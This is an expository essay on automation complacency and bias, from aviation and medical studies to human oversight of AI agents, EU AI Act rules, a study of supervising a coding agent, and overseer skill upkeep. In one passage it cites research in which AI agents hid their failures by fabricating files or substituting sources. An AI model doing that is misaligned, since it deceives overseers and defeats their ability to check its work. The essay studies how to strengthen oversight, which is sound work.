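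The experiment is less informative about automation that rarely fails. Even the more reliable routine missed one malfunction in eight, and the less reliable one missed nearly half. No airline would accept either rate in an autopilot. The difference between 33% and 82% therefore shows the effect of constant reliability, not very high reliability. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once. People again missed the failure more often when they had other tasks. With those tasks, they also missed it more often late in a session than early on.

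Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency in 1989 and did not find it. In *Detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task with and without computer aiding*, participants watched simulated air traffic for two hours, some of them with a computer that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. When the computer failed to point one out, the people who had been relying on it did about as well as those who had never had it. The participants had no other work, so this result is consistent with that of Parasuraman and colleagues, who found almost perfect detection under the same condition.

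In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later evidence and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Taking the machine's word

An operator can look at the right display and still defer to the automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied this with airline pilots in a simulator. When the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine, although its other indicators stayed normal. Pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Many later remembered seeing supporting signs that had not been there. The pilots also made omission errors, failing to notice when the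 automation did not carry out an instruction and gave no warning.

The fire result may reflect reasonable caution. Ignoring a real fire can kill everyone on board, and an aircraft can fly on its remaining engine, so a pilot might act on a warning that is only probably true. The false memories are harder to excuse, because they suggest that the message shaped what pilots believed they had checked.

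Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) added a comparison group in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students could have avoided both kinds of error by relying on the gauges. However, they were novices and had nothing at stake.

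*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar result among professionals. The software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. For cancers the software failed to mark, readers using it made the right decision 21% of the time, and readers without it 46% of the time. For cancers where it marked the wrong place, the figures were 53% and 66%. Examining the images was the readers' whole task, so they must have looked at them, but they apparently took the absence of a mark as evidence that the patient was healthy. The results show how much less a second opinion adds when the second reader has already seen the first, but they do not measure the software's overall effect in a clinic, because the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that it missed.

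### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), he argued that people monitoring several things should check each one according to how often it fails and how serious a missed failure would be. They should rarely check a very reliable system, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some of its failures. Researchers can call that person complacent only after showing that they checked less often than they should have.

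This is a good objection to much of the early work, including the 1993 experiment, which recorded whether people caught failures but had no standard for how often they should check. However, it does not fully explain the result. By Moray's own principle, people should check half-reliable automation often, and the participants who had it were among those who did badly. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) addressed the objection more directly. Participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults, and the experimenters knew exactly which readings a person had to open to verify each diagnosis. Participants routinely opened too few. Most still did not follow the computer when it gave a wrong diagnosis, so insufficient checking made following it more likely but not inevitable.

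Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had a different complaint in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They called complacency a folk label, an everyday word that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. An investigator sees that a crew missed something, concludes that the crew was complacent, and then offers complacency as the reason they missed it. Nothing could prove such an explanation wrong. The criticism is fair for many accident reports, but it applies less to an experiment like Bahner's, where the researchers counted a person's checks before the failure happened and could have found that there were enough.

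The label also tends to put the fault in the operator's character, which the experiments don't support. Similar people caught 33% of failures in one set-up and nearly all of them in another. In their 2024 article, Hollnagel and Dekker extend the criticism to their field's usual remedies, which they list as training, procedures, design and automation.

### What gets people to check

Accountability is one remedy that has worked in experiments. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect. Operators are usually accountable for output as well as safety, so the benefit probably depends on which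 one their managers ask about.

Experiencing failures also helps. Bahner and colleagues exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training, and these people later checked more thoroughly than participants who had only been warned that the computer could be wrong. Bainbridge objected to making a working system fail more often because operators would stop trusting it, but failures that happen only in training avoid this problem. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried something closer to her proposal that operators regularly take manual control in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants did the automated task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they were better at detecting failures afterwards. Bainbridge meant manual control to preserve skill, but it seems to help attention as well.

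In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had pilots fly a simulator with an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who could see a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more willing to change their response when its advice was wrong. This works only if the displayed confidence falls when the aid is likely to be wrong, and showing high confidence in wrong advice would make matters worse.

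Other obvious remedies have had limited success. Adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias among students, who missed unannounced events (omission errors) and followed bad advice (commission errors) about as often in pairs as alone. Moving the automated display to the centre of the screen, next to the task people were doing by hand, did not remove complacency either. In the experiment with pairs, training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because wrong advice at least gives a person something to doubt. Parasuraman and Manzey's statement that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore slightly too strong.

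### Fewer failures and weaker checks

Poor monitoring does not by itself make automation a bad idea. The number of failures that get past the operator depends on how many occur as well as on how many the operator catches:

missed failures = failure rate × share undetected

In an invented example, a process fails 10 times in every 1,000 cases, and its operators catch 80% of the failures. The owners then install better automation, which fails once per 1,000 cases. With fewer failures to find and more work elsewhere, the operators now catch 30%.

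| Situation | Failures per 1,000 cases | Share detected | Missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| After, as the owners planned | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| After, in fact | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |

The process has become almost three times safer, but it is still three and a half times more dangerous than the owners believe, because they assumed that their operators would be as watchful as before. An owner who looks only at the falling number of missed failures will see no reason to question that assumption. The operators now contribute little, since the process would miss one failure per 1,000 cases without them and misses 0.7 with them.

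Automation reduces undetected failures only if it cuts total failures by a larger factor than it raises the share that go undetected. In the example, that share rises from 20% to 70%, so cutting failures only to 4 per 1,000 would leave 2.8 undetected, more than at the start. The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally serious and that detected failures cause no harm. But an operator can notice a failure and still handle it badly, as some of the pilots in the previous section did.

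Aviation offers the best evidence on whether automation has reduced harm overall. Airbus's regularly updated *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* sorts jets into four generations. The early jets had simple autopilots, the second generation had more capable ones, the third added electronic displays and flight management computers, and the fourth has computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. The fourth has also had a lower rate than the third in the same years, which matters because air travel as a whole was becoming safer.

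These figures support the view that automation has made flying safer, but they do not show by how much, because newer aircraft also have better engines and structures, and the airlines that buy them may train their crews better. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells fourth-generation aircraft. The fall in accidents in which pilots lost control is more specific evidence. These accidents became much rarer with the fourth generation, which has automatic protections designed to prevent them. The protections act without waiting for a pilot to notice a problem, so their success is not evidence that human monitoring works. The aircraft on Air France flight 447 was also fourth-generation, but it lost its automatic stall protection along with its airspeed readings, so the crew had to deal with the stall themselves.

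## Human oversight of AI

Laws on AI often require a person to watch a system while it works and to step in when it goes wrong, the two jobs that Bainbridge said automation leaves to the operator. These jobs are usually called human oversight, a term that covers any arrangement for people to monitor, intervene in and override an AI system.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but Article 14 does not require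 anyone to prevent the bias. This protection is modest, since training about the bias had only partial success in the student experiments described earlier.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act has no rule on how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. Regulators may also find the requirement hard to enforce, since traditional compliance tests cannot easily measure effective oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

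These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's examples of these systems are AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

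People who think such rules are too weak often ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might choose and attack a target while the person nominally in charge merely approved it. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which Crick (2026) summarises in *Human rights in the loop*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who can understand their role and bear responsibility ("tracing"). A person who approves decisions they cannot understand fails the tracing condition, even if they have many controls.

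In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies. According to Crick, Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed or controversial systems by giving false reassurance. That reassurance can do harm even where overseers catch some errors, because an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

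The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, has since taken a similar view. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It said that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement, and that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick, who advises a UK government department on science but was writing personally, adds that the reviewer also needs permission, practical power and time to act on that view. The committee's recommendations are not law. Privacy International, the campaign group behind *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, says the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

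### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a task with little human direction. It might plan a change to a program, edit the files, run the tests and report back. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise such agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer."

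Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that produces plans, actions and text faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The user gets tired and approves without looking closely. Because the agent now does the work, the user also gets less of the practice needed to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's industrial plants did not have. Developers may train later versions of the agent on users' approvals, and if tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will produce more of it. Mitchell and colleagues have no data showing that this happens.

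Their evidence for the rest is good on shallow checking but much weaker on lasting harm to people's abilities. In a 2026 interview study that Passi co-wrote, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. On lasting harm, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that the study had only 54 participants and that a published comment has since criticised its analysis. They also describe contrary evidence, including two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Calculators are an imperfect comparison, because the student still has to work out what to calculate. But apart from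 the disputed colonoscopy study, there is little field evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI, and none of this research followed people who supervised agents over months or years.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
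- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but people seldom read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface cures the fatigue of a long session.
- Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences would not achieve it because users prefer confident, agreeable answers.

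The reply about adaptation is the weakest, because it shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine but not that people can't learn to supervise one.

### Supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python had to use the agent to complete six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but did not meet the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

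In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| On tasks with a silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
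| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

Nearly all participants checked the agent's work. Most of their mistakes were in choosing what to check, and some were in reading the result. They were also usually unaware that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Participants who knew more Python did better. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

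Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. This would fit the earlier research on complacency, but the lower figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

No group in the experiment reviewed code written by a human programmer, so it cannot show that working with an agent made people worse reviewers. It also lasted only one session, which is too short to test whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it over time. Participants improved, probably partly because the researchers showed them their first-round results. Few people at work would learn so quickly which defects they had missed. The experiment also had far more silent defects than a good agent would produce, and people at work could be worse at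 detecting them because they are rarer. On the other hand, one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Where the comparison with Bainbridge's operators holds

Bainbridge saw that it is hard for a person to check a computer that is faster and better informed, and the volume of AI output makes this harder. Mitchell and colleagues note that the records of an agent's work are long and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice.

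The volume of output to check is a problem even on a small scale. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

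The comparison also holds when the work exceeds the reviewer's expertise. Agents let people produce programs they could not have written themselves, and one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* accepted code while understanding only what it should output. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. A reviewer who could not have written the code is worse off than Bainbridge's first generation of operators, who had run their plants by hand.

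Reviewers of an agent's work also lack working storage, because they did not make the decisions themselves. Reading the agent's record of what it did takes time, and the record may be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, and the coding experiment supports her, since participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail.

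### Pausing, sampling and proof

Much of Bainbridge's argument assumes a process that keeps running while the operator thinks. A program awaiting release does not get worse in the meantime, so its reviewer can run it again, ask a colleague or come back tomorrow, and seldom has to take over suddenly. An agent working on live systems, however, can delete files, send money or publish private data before anyone reacts. Developers can make the agent stop for approval before such actions and let it do harmless ones freely, which also leaves fewer requests to read. Waiting for approval loses some of the speed that people wanted from an agent.

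People need not check every output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which people study results across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight suits common errors, such as a grading system consistently marking one group too harshly, but it protects poorly against rare disasters. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one, and the harm may already be done by the time someone reviews it.

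Computer-checked proofs are the clearest exception to Bainbridge's "impossible task". An AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean then tests whether every step follows from the rules. Finding the proof may take more ability than any person has, but checking it is routine for a fairly small program. The human reviewer does not have to redo the reasoning or stay alert. Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program meets a precise specification.

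Somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right. Suppose engineers ask for a program to sort a list of names but specify only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The engineers forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. The refund error in *Looks Fine to Me* got through for a similar reason. The automatic checks worked, but none covered refunds. A specification is often much shorter than the program, so checking the specification instead can still save the reviewer a lot of work. But nobody can write a complete specification of a fair grade or a sensible diagnosis.

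The checker may also be wrong. Experts can examine a small proof checker thoroughly and compare its verdicts with another checker's. An AI system that reviews another AI system's work is harder to trust, because the two may make the same mistakes. Gan and Gan recommend testing such a checker regularly on new cases whose correct answers people have established independently, which requires people who can still work out those answers.

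### Keeping people able to check

A better automatic checker may leave fewer people with the skill to catch errors themselves. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that chooses how much to spend on practice and training. While it is working, a better checker leaves fewer errors for extra human skill to prevent, so the organisation spends less on both. When the checker breaks down, the staff are out of practice.

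| In the model | Less informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed during interruptions, on average | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Errors missed over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The organisation with the better checker misses fewer errors overall, so its choice may still be reasonable. But it is at serious risk if a single error during an interruption could be catastrophic, or if an attacker can wait for an interruption. These figures are based on assumed values, not data from a real organisation. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable, in which case a better checker could encourage training.

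An organisation cannot simply promise to retrain people when the checker fails, because their skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate the reserve it needs at the start:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share of skill kept per period)^(periods until training takes effect − 1)

If people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next and new training takes four periods to take effect, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). It can start with less if it can suspend the work, use a second checker or tolerate more false alarms.

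Most proposals for maintaining overseers' skills resemble Bainbridge's. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to take periods of manual control. Regulators already require regular practice in some other fields. Gan and Gan report that licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and pass an annual operating test. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within 90 days. These rules guarantee some practice, but not that it is enough or of the right kind. A study of 126 airline pilots found that recent practice predicted precise manual flying better than total experience did. This supports requiring regular practice, but doesn't prove that practice caused the skill. No trial has tested whether regular unaided work keeps people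 good at supervising AI agents.

Planting known errors in an agent's output is the nearest equivalent to Bainbridge's simulators. It gives reviewers practice with failures they would otherwise rarely meet, and shows managers whether reviewers catch them. In the process-plant experiment described earlier, encountering wrong diagnoses during training made people check more thoroughly. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* also suggests that such experience helps, but participants may also have become more used to the tasks. Planted errors can only represent kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of, a limit Bainbridge also saw in simulators. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to judge staff.

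Another of their proposals, that people record their own view before seeing the machine's output, has more direct support. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures reduced overreliance on AI advice, though users tended to dislike them. But the experiment tested help with single decisions. Forming an independent view of an agent's long series of actions could mean redoing much of the work.

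Gan and Gan propose a trial that would directly test for a loss of skill. Teams would receive an automatic checker in random order, and researchers would periodically take it away and measure how many errors people found without it. Researchers would also randomly assign training, separately from the checker, to test whether practice prevents the decline. The trial would have to be large, because they estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases is too imprecise to detect the loss their model predicts over a single period.
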